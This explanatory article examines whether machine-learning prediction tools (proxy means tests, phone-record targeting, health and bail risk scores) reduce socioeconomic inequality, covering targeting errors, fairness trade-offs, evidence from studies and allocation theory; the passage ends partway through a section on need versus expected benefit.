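# Can big data and machine learning reduce socioeconomic inequality? The documented cases and what they show

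## What it would mean for a prediction tool to reduce inequality

Governments, charities, lenders and hospitals use statistical predictions to decide who receives aid, credit, medical care or official scrutiny. These predictions draw on big data, the very large sets of records that tax offices, clinics, mobile networks and satellites produce, and on machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Supporters expect such tools to direct help to people whom existing systems overlook, while critics expect them to reinforce the disadvantages already reflected in the records.

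Some prediction tools have brought aid to poor people whom an older method would have missed, while others have cut poor people off from aid or flagged them as suspicious. The evidence covers particular programmes and services, not the distribution of income across a whole country. Within a programme, a tool's effect depends largely on what outcome it predicts, how much help is available, and what method it replaced.

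### Equity, and three results that are easy to confuse

Socioeconomic equity means a fairer distribution of income, services and opportunities between richer and poorer people, including groups whose disadvantage stems from race, sex or place. Definitions differ in how much equality they require. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2006* (2005) defined equity as equal opportunity together with freedom from extreme deprivation. It did not aim for equal outcomes, because talent, effort and luck would produce some differences even if opportunities were equal. Reddy (2005), in a review also titled *World Development Report 2006*, pointed out that earlier reports in the series had dealt with absolute disadvantage (how badly off people are), whereas this one dealt with relative inequality (how far apart they are). A prediction tool can make poor people better off without narrowing the gap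 between them and richer people.

Suppose a nutrition programme reaches 60% of eligible poor families in a country's cities and 30% in its villages. A tool that raises urban coverage to 80% brings aid to more poor families but widens the gap between city and village from 30 points to 50. A tool that raises village coverage to 50% and leaves the cities unchanged narrows the gap to 10 points. If coverage rises by ten points in both, both groups gain and the gap stays at 30. A gap can also close for a bad reason, as this one would if urban coverage fell to 30%. Anyone who claims that a tool reduced inequality therefore has to state which groups they compared and what happened to each.

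### How people build and use a score

A government that wants to send cash to its poorest households may not know their incomes, because most people work informally and no employer reports their wages. It can use a household survey in which interviewers recorded each family's income along with easily observed facts such as schooling, household size and possessions. The recorded income is the label, the outcome to be predicted. A training procedure searches for the formula that best predicts the label from the observed facts, and that formula is the model. Officials then apply it to families outside the survey, for whom they have only the observed facts. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), which describes this arrangement, says agencies do not just ask applicants what they earn because trustworthy answers are expensive to collect on such a scale and applicants have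 strong incentives to under-report.

The model gives each family a score that estimates its living standard. Hospitals and child-protection offices more often use a risk score, a number or rank that estimates how likely a person is to have some future outcome. Someone then has to choose a cut-off, the score at which a person qualifies for help or attracts scrutiny. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of such models, argued in an interview with the Python Software Foundation (2017) that choosing between these mistakes is a moral decision when the stakes are high, and that data scientists should put it to policy makers instead of making it themselves.

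A score affects people only through the decisions based on it. In some programmes a fixed rule sets the decision from the score. In others a caseworker, judge or doctor sees the score and may overrule it, so the effect depends on their choices as well as on the model.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two programs that the word "algorithm" tends to cover, the trainer and the screener. The trainer takes past data and an objective and produces the screener, a formula that scores each new candidate. Human choices enter mainly through the trainer, when people decide which outcome to predict, which facts about people to use, and whose records to learn from. Any of these choices can produce a disparity, a difference between groups in decisions or outcomes. Real differences in circumstances can also produce one, for example when pupils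 from badly funded schools send in weaker college applications.

### Targeting errors and the proxy means test

Targeting means choosing which people receive a limited benefit or service, and studies of it usually report two error rates. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025) gives the standard formulas, which in words are:

- Exclusion error = poor households left out ÷ all poor households
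- Inclusion error = non-poor households let in ÷ all households let in

When a program can't fund every poor household, better prediction can eliminate inclusion error, the share of recipients who are not poor, but not exclusion error, the share of poor households that receive nothing. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 households, 200 are poor and there is money for 200 grants. If 120 grants go to poor households, 80 poor households get nothing and 80 recipients are not poor, so both errors are 40%. If the budget were halved to 100 grants, even a tool that selected only poor households would leave out 100 of the 200, so inclusion error would be zero and exclusion error 50%.

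In poorer countries, researchers usually judge a new tool against an existing method, the proxy means test. This formula estimates a household's living standard from easily observed traits such as housing and assets. The Bretton Woods Project's *Beyond the World Bank* (2024), a critical account, dates the method to Augusto Pinochet's Chile around 1980 and counts at least 60 countries that now use it. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) puts the figure at 50 or more.

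Formulas that predict households' living standards are often inaccurate. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites averages across nine African countries for a basic version, which missed about 72% of poor households (exclusion error), while about 37% of the households it selected were not poor (inclusion error). Exclusion error can exceed inclusion error only when a formula selects fewer households than are really poor. These formulas tend to do so because their predictions bunch closer to the average than real living standards do. These errors leave plenty of room for improvement, but the same paper describes the targeting gains from more flexible machine learning as often modest and variable from one setting to another.

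### Three routes to a fairer distribution

One way a prediction tool could reduce inequality is by directing scarce aid to poor people, since a fixed sum does more against poverty if more of it goes to them. The World Bank's book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* compared cash programmes across developing countries by how much each dollar reduced the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor people fall short of the poverty line. Where the poorest fifth's share of the money was ten percentage points higher, each dollar closed about ten cents more of the gap. This is a correlation across very different programmes, but it is consistent with the argument for targeting.

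Togo's government used machine learning to target aid during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it had no household-level data to identify the poorest people in rural areas. According to *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, a summary by the anti-poverty research network J-PAL, a model that combined surveys, satellite images and phone records cut exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with paying every household in selected villages. The phone-based payments would still miss the roughly 15% of households without a mobile phone, so a tool can bring aid to more poor people while leaving one very poor group further behind.

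Prediction could also reveal need that existing measures miss. Official records mostly capture the use of services, and people with poor access to services use fewer of them. A family with no clinic nearby has few medical bills, so a measure based on bills will make it look healthy. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) describes a tool that American health systems used to pick patients for extra help. The tool predicted spending on care as a stand-in for sickness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the tool understated Black patients' needs. Training it to predict a different measure could reduce this disparity, and removing the distortion would more than double the number of Black patients who received the extra help.

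The remaining route is to replace or inform a human decision that is biased or inconsistent. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of New York judges' decisions on whether to jail defendants before trial. If judges had detained the highest-risk defendants first, they could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants would have gained most, even if the judges had no racial bias, because they made up nine of every ten jail inmates. Most of their gain would come from sorting defendants more accurately. These benefits are estimated from past cases and would shrink if judges ignored the ranking.

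### The case against

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany who wrote *Automating Inequality* (2018), described these tools to Adler-Bell in *The High-Tech Poorhouse* (2018) as "more evolution than revolution". She traces them from the poorhouse through the "scientific charity" movement of the 1870s to the computers that American welfare offices introduced soon after welfare-rights campaigners had won a series of Supreme Court cases. By her figures, almost half of Americans below the poverty line received cash assistance around 1973, 30% did a decade later, and fewer than 10% did by 2018. Congress also tightened the welfare laws over those decades, so computers can explain only part of the fall.

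Eubanks objects to the data because public agencies know most about the people who depend on them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score in child protection. Its head of data analytics told Eubanks, "We definitely oversample the poor", but maintained that the data could still help protect children. About 75% of child-protection investigations concern neglect, which Eubanks considers very hard to distinguish from the ordinary conditions of poverty. She gives the county full credit for publishing its methods and consulting the public, but she still thinks the system is dangerous, and better design would not resolve her objection.

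*Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2016) describes how a score can reinforce itself. In O'Neil's example, employers screen applicants by credit score. People with low scores find less work, joblessness lowers their scores further, and the employers never learn how many good workers they turned away. Wealthier people often escape such treatment because institutions deal with them in person, through interviews and recommendations. Scientific American's review, also titled *Weapons of Math Destruction*, summarises the harmful models she describes as sharing opacity, scale and damage.

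The Princeton sociologist Ruha Benjamin writes in *Assessing risk, automating racism* that American health data come out of a history of segregated hospitals and unequal insurance, and that tools trained on such data can continue old discrimination while appearing neutral. She calls this the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow segregation laws, and wants tools that evaluate how institutions produce risk instead of scoring individuals. But at an event reported in Scienceline's *Algorithms can help us combat racial bias if we use them wisely* (2023), she said the technology "can play a role" if people take the social infrastructure seriously.

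Critics also argue that targeting distracts from funding. Los Angeles ranks homeless people by vulnerability, and when Eubanks studied the system, 58,000 of them were competing for a handful of resources. She asks whether anyone should accept triage for basic human rights. *Exclusion by design* links the proxy means test to politics that favour low taxes and limited social spending. The World Bank's book defends targeting but concedes that it "cannot make up for gross insufficiency of funding". In low-income countries, social assistance of any kind reaches only 17% of the poorest fifth. It is less certain that targeting itself causes low budgets. One theory holds that narrow benefits attract fewer voters and therefore less money, but the book finds the empirical support rather weak.

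In *AI public value creation*, Cordella and Gualdi (2026) studied Peru's household targeting system and concluded that once officials build a narrow, quantifiable definition of need into data categories and code, it is hard to revise through democratic politics.

### The case for

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who co-wrote the study of the health tool, is encouraged by how he and his colleagues found the fault. Years earlier, he and Marianne Bertrand had sent employers fictitious résumés, half of them under distinctively Black names, and found that a white name raised callbacks for interviews by 50%. That experiment took months of faxed applications and could not show which firms discriminated. With the health tool, the researchers could in effect test what it would do with each of hundreds of thousands of patients and map the racial differences. They then built a prototype of a repaired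 version. Mullainathan observes that nobody has a comparable repair for hiring managers, and implicit bias training appears to have modest effects at best.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and their co-authors argue that discrimination can be easier to investigate in an algorithm than in a human decision. An investigator can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the score changes, or look up which outcome the algorithm was trained to predict. A manager asked the same questions may lie or not know the answer. They also see a case for letting some models use race. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black pupils, only a model that takes race into account can detect that those pupils do better at college than their letters suggest, and correct for it. All of this depends on rules that force developers to store their data and open it to examination. Mullainathan wrote in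 2019 that such rules did not exist.

The legal scholar Orly Lobel argues in *The equality machine* that society can direct technology towards its values, and that digital tools often detect discrimination better than people do. In *Reply to the Dream Team*, she complains that the focus on harm has led to fewer government interventions. *The Law of AI for Good* (2023) lists a right to automated decision-making.

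The two camps disagree more about what a prediction tool should be compared with than about how it fails. Mullainathan and his co-authors compare an algorithm with the person who would otherwise decide, under the existing budget. Eubanks and the opponents of the proxy means test compare it with a more generous system or a universal benefit. A tool can outperform the caseworker and still do worse than the universal benefit. Even comparing a tool with a caseworker requires a measure that applies to both. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose judging both people and algorithms by whether they favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the intent.

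The weak point in the hopeful argument is access to the algorithms. Benjamin notes that most analysts cannot examine widely used proprietary tools, and that the health study was one of the first in which researchers could examine both the inputs and outputs of such a system. An algorithm may be easy to inspect in principle, but outsiders cannot inspect it unless its owner allows them to or a law requires it.

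### The kinds of evidence

Researchers and reporters have produced six kinds of evidence on whether these tools help:

- Theoretical work derives, from stated assumptions, when better prediction should benefit the worst-off.
- Accuracy tests check a model's estimates against surveys that measured people's living standards.
- Re-analyses apply a new decision rule to past records and estimate what would have happened.
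- Randomised trials assign people or cases to a tool by chance, so that researchers can credit later differences to it.
- Studies of systems in use compare outcomes before and after a tool arrived, or between places with and without it.
- Investigations by journalists, auditors and courts trace the harm that working systems did to the people they scored.

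## How an effect on inequality is measured

### Targeting errors and the cost of screening

The example district has 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, and money for 200 grants. Officials would reach 120 of the poor households if they chose recipients using a household survey, and 100 if they used phone records. Exclusion error and inclusion error are both 40% with the survey, as before, and 50% with phone records. The two rates match because there are as many grants as poor households, so for each poor household left out, a non-poor household gets a grant. Researchers sometimes set up their tests this way and then report a single error rate, as in *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022).

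The survey can lose its advantage if its cost comes out of the grant budget. If phone screening is free, a budget of $20,000 pays for 200 grants of $100. Interviewing all 1,000 households at $4 each costs $4,000 and leaves 160 grants. If 60% of those still go to poor households, the survey reaches 96 of them, four fewer than the phone records do. At $1.25 per interview, the budget would still cover 187 grants, and the survey would reach about 112 poor households, more than the phone records do. The survey also does better when grants are larger. With $500 grants and a $100,000 budget, the $4 interviews would use up the money for only eight grants.

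*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) is the source of both interview prices: the roughly $1.25 per household that the researchers paid in southern Bangladesh, and the $4 median in published research. The paper compares phone records with a proxy means test for two cash programmes of roughly $5 million each. In its welfare formula, an extra dollar counts one-eighth as much for a household that already consumes twice as much, so aid that reaches the very poor carries more weight. Each method's score is its benefit as a share of what perfect, costless targeting would have achieved. In Bangladesh the proxy means test scored 58.5% and phone records 45.1%. In Togo, where a similar sum had to cover twice as many screened households, phone records scored slightly higher, at 68.1% against 65.7%. The Togo data left out households that the researchers could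 not match to a phone, which favours the phone method.

The way researchers measure benefits can also change their advice. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* simulates a programme in Ethiopia that surveys 20% of households and pays 5% of them. The programme already divides its money well between surveys and grants if the goal is to reach as many poor households as possible, but it should spend less on grants and more on surveys if benefits are measured with a welfare formula like the one Aiken and colleagues used.

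### Gaps between groups with different needs

Now suppose the district's villages have 500 households in total, 150 of them poor, and its town has 500, 50 of them poor. Leaving survey costs aside, suppose also that the 200 grants reach 80 poor households in the villages and 40 in the town, and that 40 grants in each place go to households that are not poor.

| Measure | Formula | Villages | Town |
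|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | recipients ÷ all households | 120 ÷ 500 = 24% | 80 ÷ 500 = 16% |
| Exclusion error (false negative rate) | poor households left out ÷ all poor households | 70 ÷ 150 = 47% | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |
| False positive rate | non-poor recipients ÷ all non-poor households | 40 ÷ 350 = 11% | 40 ÷ 450 = 9% |
| Inclusion error | non-poor recipients ÷ all recipients | 40 ÷ 120 = 33% | 40 ÷ 80 = 50% |

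The overall selection rate is eight percentage points higher in the villages than in the towns, yet a poor village household is more than twice as likely as a poor town household to get nothing. This is because poverty is three times as common in the villages, and the somewhat higher selection rate does not make up for that. Studies of inequality therefore try to compare people with equal need, such as poor households in both places or equally sick patients of different races.

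Closing a raw gap can hurt the group it is meant to help. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that recommends lung cancer screening for anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 2%, the level above which the expected benefit of a scan outweighs its downsides. In the study's data, 74% of Black people and 62% of White people were above that level, compared with 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian people. Closing this gap by screening 62% of every group would mean scanning Asian and Hispanic people with risks as low as 1.2% and refusing scans to Black people with risks below about 2.6%.

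That argument holds only if the scores are right for each group. The usual check is calibration, which requires a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it:

P(outcome | score = s, group) = s

When a score is calibrated, 30% of the people who score 30% should turn out to have the outcome, in every group. Calibration depends on which outcome is used as the label. Coots and colleagues point out that the American health tool was well calibrated for spending but not for sickness, so a researcher who treated its score as a measure of need would have missed the disparity.

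### Why the group measures conflict

Officials in the example might try to equalise both targeting errors. They could give 150 grants to the villages, reaching 90 of the 150 poor households, and 50 to the town, reaching 30 of the 50. Exclusion error and inclusion error would then be 40% in both places. But the false positive rate would be 60 ÷ 350, or 17%, in the villages and 20 ÷ 450, or 4%, in the town.

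No cleverer allocation could avoid this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out an identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017. In the terms used here, with p for the share of a group that is poor (its base rate), it reads:

False positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [inclusion error ÷ (1 − inclusion error)] × (1 − exclusion error)

If both errors are the same in two groups, only the first factor can differ, and it differs whenever their base rates do. Here the first factor is 0.43 for the villages and 0.11 for the town.

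Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Suppose a score is calibrated in both groups, and that in both groups the average score is x for people who have the outcome and y for people who do not. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so p = px + (1 − p)y. Rearranging gives p ÷ (1 − p) = y ÷ (1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0. The proof applies to human judgement as much as to algorithms, and a version of it covers scores that meet the conditions only approximately.

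The theorem came from a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal courts. The journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both findings could be correct because recorded rearrest rates differed between the groups.

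The most important measure depends on what the decision does to people. In a detention decision, a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended, so unequal false positive rates are a serious injustice. In a grant programme, a false positive means giving a grant to a household that is not poor, and exclusion error, the share of poor households the programme misses, is more informative about inequality.

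### From a better estimate to a smaller gap

Researchers often summarise a tool's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), cites values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six tools used before trial. The AUC measures how well a tool ranks people, but a better ranking can leave most decisions unchanged.

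Coots and colleagues compared two models of diabetes risk, one of which took race into account. The model that included race was substantially more accurate, but both gave 94% of people the same screening recommendation. Those whose recommendation changed were mostly near the cut-off, where the benefits of screening barely exceed its costs. Including race therefore raised the estimated overall benefit by only 0.2%.

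Even when decisions change, the people affected gain only if the help works. Their gains can also widen a gap, as in the nutrition programme that raised coverage only in the cities.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Outcomes are harder to measure when past decisions determined which ones anyone could see. Imagine 100 defendants who look identical in court records. A judge releases 60 of them and jails the 40 who seemed unreliable in person. Twelve of the 60 miss their court date, so a model trained on these records estimates a 20% risk for all 100. If 40% of the jailed defendants would have missed court, the true figure is 28%, but nobody could learn that from the records. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it is also common outside the courts, where, for example, a lender never learns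 whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method of doing so relies on assumptions that nobody can verify.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail in New York, is the best-known attempt to deal with the problem of missing outcomes. Cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, and some judges released more defendants than others. The lenient judges therefore released some people whom stricter judges would have jailed, and those people's records supplied some of the missing outcomes. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tested a range of assumptions. Bail also suited a comparison between judges and a model because the law required these judges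 to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. A sentencing judge may also weigh punishment or deterrence, and would look mistaken when compared with a model that predicts only reoffending.

Besides the potential 42% cut in jailing, the researchers estimated that their algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Crime here mainly meant failing to appear in court. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people harshly if the current charge was serious. The simulated gains came from a flexible machine-learning model, but most courts that use scores rely on simpler formulas.

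### How judges used the scores

Judges often overrule the scores they are given. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city that had used a bail score for years. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges would not look unskilled for releasing more people. On average, the judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In a survey, these judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, which the algorithm did not take into account. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

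Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to a risk score but also departed from it systematically. The score did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In simulations, following the score strictly would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened the sentences of young defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges' departures from the score were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

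The first randomised trial of a risk score in court covered 1,891 cases. Seeing the score did not significantly change how often judges made either kind of mistake, and the result was similar across race and gender. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that judges went against the score in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually because it was harsher than they were. On its own, the score produced more false positives than the judges did. This doesn't contradict the mid-Atlantic result, because the tools were different and a harsher cut-off produces more false positives even when the underlying ranking is good. But little of the improvement simulated in New York has appeared in courts that use scores.

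### What each study design can establish

| Design | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | How closely a tool's estimates match a trusted measurement | Whether anyone would act on the estimates or benefit from them |
| Re-analysis | What another rule would have done in past cases if people had followed it | Missing outcomes, and how staff and applicants would react |
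| Randomised trial | The average effect of introducing the tool in the setting studied | Effects elsewhere, and differences between small groups |
| Before-and-after comparison with a control group | The effect of a tool in use, if both places would otherwise have changed alike | Whether something else changed in only one place |
| Matched comparison | Whether people scored by a tool fared differently from similar people who were not | Differences between them that the records do not capture |
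| Investigation | That a system harmed particular people, and how | How common the harm was, and whether the old method did more |

A control group matters because programmes change for many reasons. If coverage of poor households rises from 50% to 60% after a district adopts a tool, but also rises from 50% to 57% in a similar district without it, the better estimate of the tool's effect is three percentage points rather than ten.

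Matching is weaker because staff or agencies that choose to use a tool may differ from those that don't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 22 non-randomised studies of court risk scores. Together, the studies suggested small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but the reviewers rated more than half of them as at serious risk of bias and considered the evidence weak.

Random assignment removes that bias but does not let researchers observe every outcome. In the court trial, nobody could observe how defendants given cash bail would have behaved under a lighter condition. Trials are also often too small to answer questions about inequality. To test whether a tool helped poor people more than richer people, researchers must compare two effects, each estimated from only part of the sample. If the two groups are of equal size, detecting a difference between the two effects takes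 about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

### The comparator

Each of these designs compares a tool with an alternative, and the result can depend on which alternative the researchers choose. A lottery for the 200 grants would reach about 40 poor households, so a survey that reaches 120 triples the number. The survey reaches only 20 more than the phone records do, and it would reach 10 fewer than local officials who already reached 130.

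The comparator can also be stronger or weaker than the methods in actual use. Aiken and colleagues built their proxy means test with modern machine learning and let it use any question. They expected it to outperform most of the formulas governments use, so phone records might do better against an ordinary formula. Some laboratory studies have compared volunteers with court risk scores but given the volunteers only tidy, relevant facts. The volunteers represent judges poorly, because judges work from police reports, victims' statements and their impressions of the defendant.

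If the district divided its $20,000 equally as a universal benefit, each household would receive $20. Exclusion error would be zero, but poor households would receive $4,000 in total, compared with $12,000 if the survey were free and 120 of the $100 grants reached them. Paying every household $100 would leave no poor household worse off than under the survey, but it would cost $100,000. Whether the survey reduces inequality compared with a universal benefit therefore depends on whether the government would spend the extra $80,000, which an accuracy test can't show.

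## What theory says about when better prediction helps the worst-off

The example district could reach more of its poor households by predicting better, paying for more grants, or giving a grant to everyone in its poorest villages without predicting anything. Researchers have compared these options using mathematical models, and the results depend heavily on how much prediction costs and whose gains count most.

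### The allocation problem

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, model a government that wants to find the people in greatest need. Four quantities define the problem:

- Y is each person's welfare, such as income, which officials cannot observe directly.
- β is the share of the population that counts as worst-off.
- α is capacity, the share of the population that the programme can select.
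- R² is the share of the variation in welfare that the predictor explains, from 0 for a useless predictor to 1 for a perfect one.

Officials rank everyone by predicted welfare and select from the bottom until capacity runs out. The value of the system, V, is the share of the worst-off they select, or one minus the exclusion error. Inclusion errors matter only because they use up places.

To calculate V, the paper assumes that welfare and the prediction errors both follow a bell curve, and that the errors are unrelated to the predictions. Then:

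V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) ÷ β

Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the population into a cut-off on the bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that predicted and actual welfare both fall below their cut-offs, given a correlation of √R² between them.

In the example district, 20% of households are poor and there are enough grants for 20% of households. If the predictor explains 25% of the variation in living standards, V is 44%. The 200 grants then reach 87 of the 200 poor households, compared with about 40 in a lottery.

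### More accuracy or more places

Suppose the district can improve one thing. Under the same formula, raising the number of grants from 200 to 300 would bring the number of poor households reached from 87 to 115. Raising R² from 25% to 35% would bring it to only 98. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues express this comparison as the prediction-access ratio:

Prediction-access ratio = gain from more capacity ÷ gain from better prediction

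In the district, the ratio is 28 ÷ 11, or about 2.5. The extra 100 grants would cost $10,000 at $100 each, so improving prediction would be the better buy only if it cost less than about $4,000.

The paper proves that, across a wide range of conditions, a small increase in capacity does at least as much good as an equally small increase in R². The proof covers cases where the predictor explains between 15% and 85% of the variation, the worst-off group makes up between 3% and 50% of the population, and capacity is no larger than that group. The ratio of the first gain to the second becomes very large when capacity is tiny, because even a perfect ranking reaches no more households than there are grants.

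Better prediction helps most when accuracy is either very low or nearly perfect, so the paper describes it as a first- and last-mile effort. In the district, raising R² from zero to 1% would reach eight more poor households. Raising it from 25% to 26% would reach about one more, and going from 99% to 100% would reach 11 more.

The first small improvement in prediction is valuable because the quality of a ranking depends on the correlation between predicted and actual welfare, which is the square root of R². An R² of 1% means a correlation of 0.1. A predictor with an R² of 99%, which few real programmes approach, still makes errors about a tenth as large as the spread in living standards, which puts many households near the cut-off on the wrong side of it. Removing the remaining errors helps only if there are about as many grants as poor households. With far fewer grants, nearly all of them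 would go to poor households anyway.

These comparisons weigh one percentage point of capacity against one percentage point of R², but the two may cost very different amounts. When capacity costs four times as much, improving prediction becomes the better investment in more situations, but programmes with very little capacity should still expand first. Improving a prediction can also take time. In a simulation of 10,000 people in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025), helping people immediately could be better than waiting for a more accurate ranking when inequality was high.

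The model also assumes that every household has a score and that scoring does not change anyone's behaviour. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, considers accuracy a poor measure of better targeting because it does not fully account for households missing from the data or for how households respond to the eligibility criteria.

### Long-term unemployment in Germany

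Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues checked their theory against the records of 274,515 German jobseekers, whose data do not follow bell curves. About 15% of the cases met Germany's definition of long-term unemployment, which is more than a year without work. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, then tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long the 2015 group stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind.

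If the employment service had selected the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment, it would have found 28% of those who became long-term unemployed. Selecting 25% would have found 56% of them. To find three-quarters, it would have had to select about 40%. At the model's actual accuracy, raising the share of jobseekers selected by ten percentage points generally found more of these people than raising R² by ten points, as the theory predicts.

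A much simpler model, a decision tree with four levels of questions, found only 1–8% fewer of the people at risk. It fits on a sheet of paper, and caseworkers can explain it. An agency could use the simple model and spend the savings on seeing more people.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* also examines German jobseekers, focusing on which data are worth collecting. Records of a person's past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the benefit, and other kinds of data added little. If each kind of data cost the same as adding five points of capacity, the agency should buy the most informative data first and then expand capacity. Both German studies measure how many at-risk people an agency would find, but not whether its help would get them back to work sooner.

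### Individuals or whole groups

A programme can also rank schools, neighbourhoods or villages by their average circumstances and send help to the worst-off ones, without making predictions about individuals. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) concluded in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* that individual prediction outperforms this approach only when inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high.

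In their basic model, help raises everyone's welfare by the same amount, up to a maximum. People already near the maximum gain little, so money spent on them is largely wasted. Individual prediction avoids that waste but uses up part of the budget. Group allocation leaves more money for help, some of which goes to well-off people in poor areas. In a simple case where groups are spread evenly around the average and everyone in a chosen group receives help, group allocation does at least as well whenever:

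p ÷ B ≥ w × [1 − g × (1 − B ÷ C)]

B is the budget, p is the cost of prediction, C is the cost of helping everyone, w is the share of people too well-off to benefit fully, and g measures how much the groups differ on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose 40% of people are well-off and the budget could cover a tenth of the population. If the well-off share ranges from 8% in the poorest group to 72% in the richest (g = 0.8), group allocation is at least as good as individual prediction once prediction costs 11% of the budget. If the share ranges only from 36% to 44% (g = 0.1), prediction would have to cost 36% of the budget before this was true. The threshold is lower when places differ greatly because knowing someone's address then provides much of the information that an individual prediction would.

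Shirali and colleagues illustrated this with family incomes in American school districts. They assumed that prediction took 20% of the budget and that local staff could exclude the best-off 30% of pupils from help. Group allocation did better in eight districts around Los Angeles, while individual prediction did better in Utah, where districts are more alike.

Several of these assumptions favour group allocation, namely that prediction costs a substantial amount, group averages are free, and local staff can recognise most of the people who don't need help. Shirali and colleagues relaxed some of them, such as by letting the gains vary with welfare and charging for group data. But if prediction costs almost nothing, as it may for a programme that already holds phone records, they proved only that group allocation comes close to individual prediction when inequality is high. They also did not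 prove that individual prediction does worse in every unequal place; in many cases, they proved only that it is not guaranteed to do better.

*Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) questioned two of the assumptions. It studied outreach workers who go door to door to help tenants avoid eviction. These workers spend time travelling between neighbourhoods, and visiting every building in an area does not screen out the tenants who are safe. The study used records on 26,770 residential properties in and around St. Louis, a highly segregated area. Its risk model classed 8.5% of the properties as high-risk, and these were widely scattered.

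They then estimated what outreach would achieve, assuming that a visit reduces the chance of eviction by 30%. For the cost of visiting every property in three neighbourhoods of St. Louis County, individual targeting would prevent an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 for the neighbourhood approach. The comparison includes the cost of travel but not of building the predictions. Still, the result shows that a segregated city can have enough eviction risk outside its highest-risk neighbourhoods to make individual prediction worthwhile.

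*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) extended Shirali and colleagues' model and found more conditions that favour targeting groups over individuals, including expensive data, low average welfare, and individual circumstances that are hard to predict. When most people are poor, choosing a whole village wastes little money. Adding strict mathematical protection for recipients' privacy hardly changed which approach was better. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* also cites research on Wisconsin schools, where early warning systems could deliver much of their value without individual predictions.

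### Need or expected benefit

The people in greatest need may not be the ones who gain most from help. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, examined this possible conflict using cash grants in rural western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave about $1,000, or 75% of an average household's annual spending, to each household with a thatched roof in villages that the researchers selected at random. Similar households in the other villages received nothing, so the researchers could estimate how much the grant affected different kinds of household.

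The researchers used 16 facts about each household, including its size and major possessions, like those used in a proxy means test. One machine-learning model predicted how much a household would consume per person without a grant, and another predicted how much the grant would raise its total consumption. The researchers trained the models for each household on data from other households, so that no prediction relied on the household's own outcome. They then compared the half of the sample with the lowest predicted consumption to the half with the largest predicted gains. Some households were in both halves.

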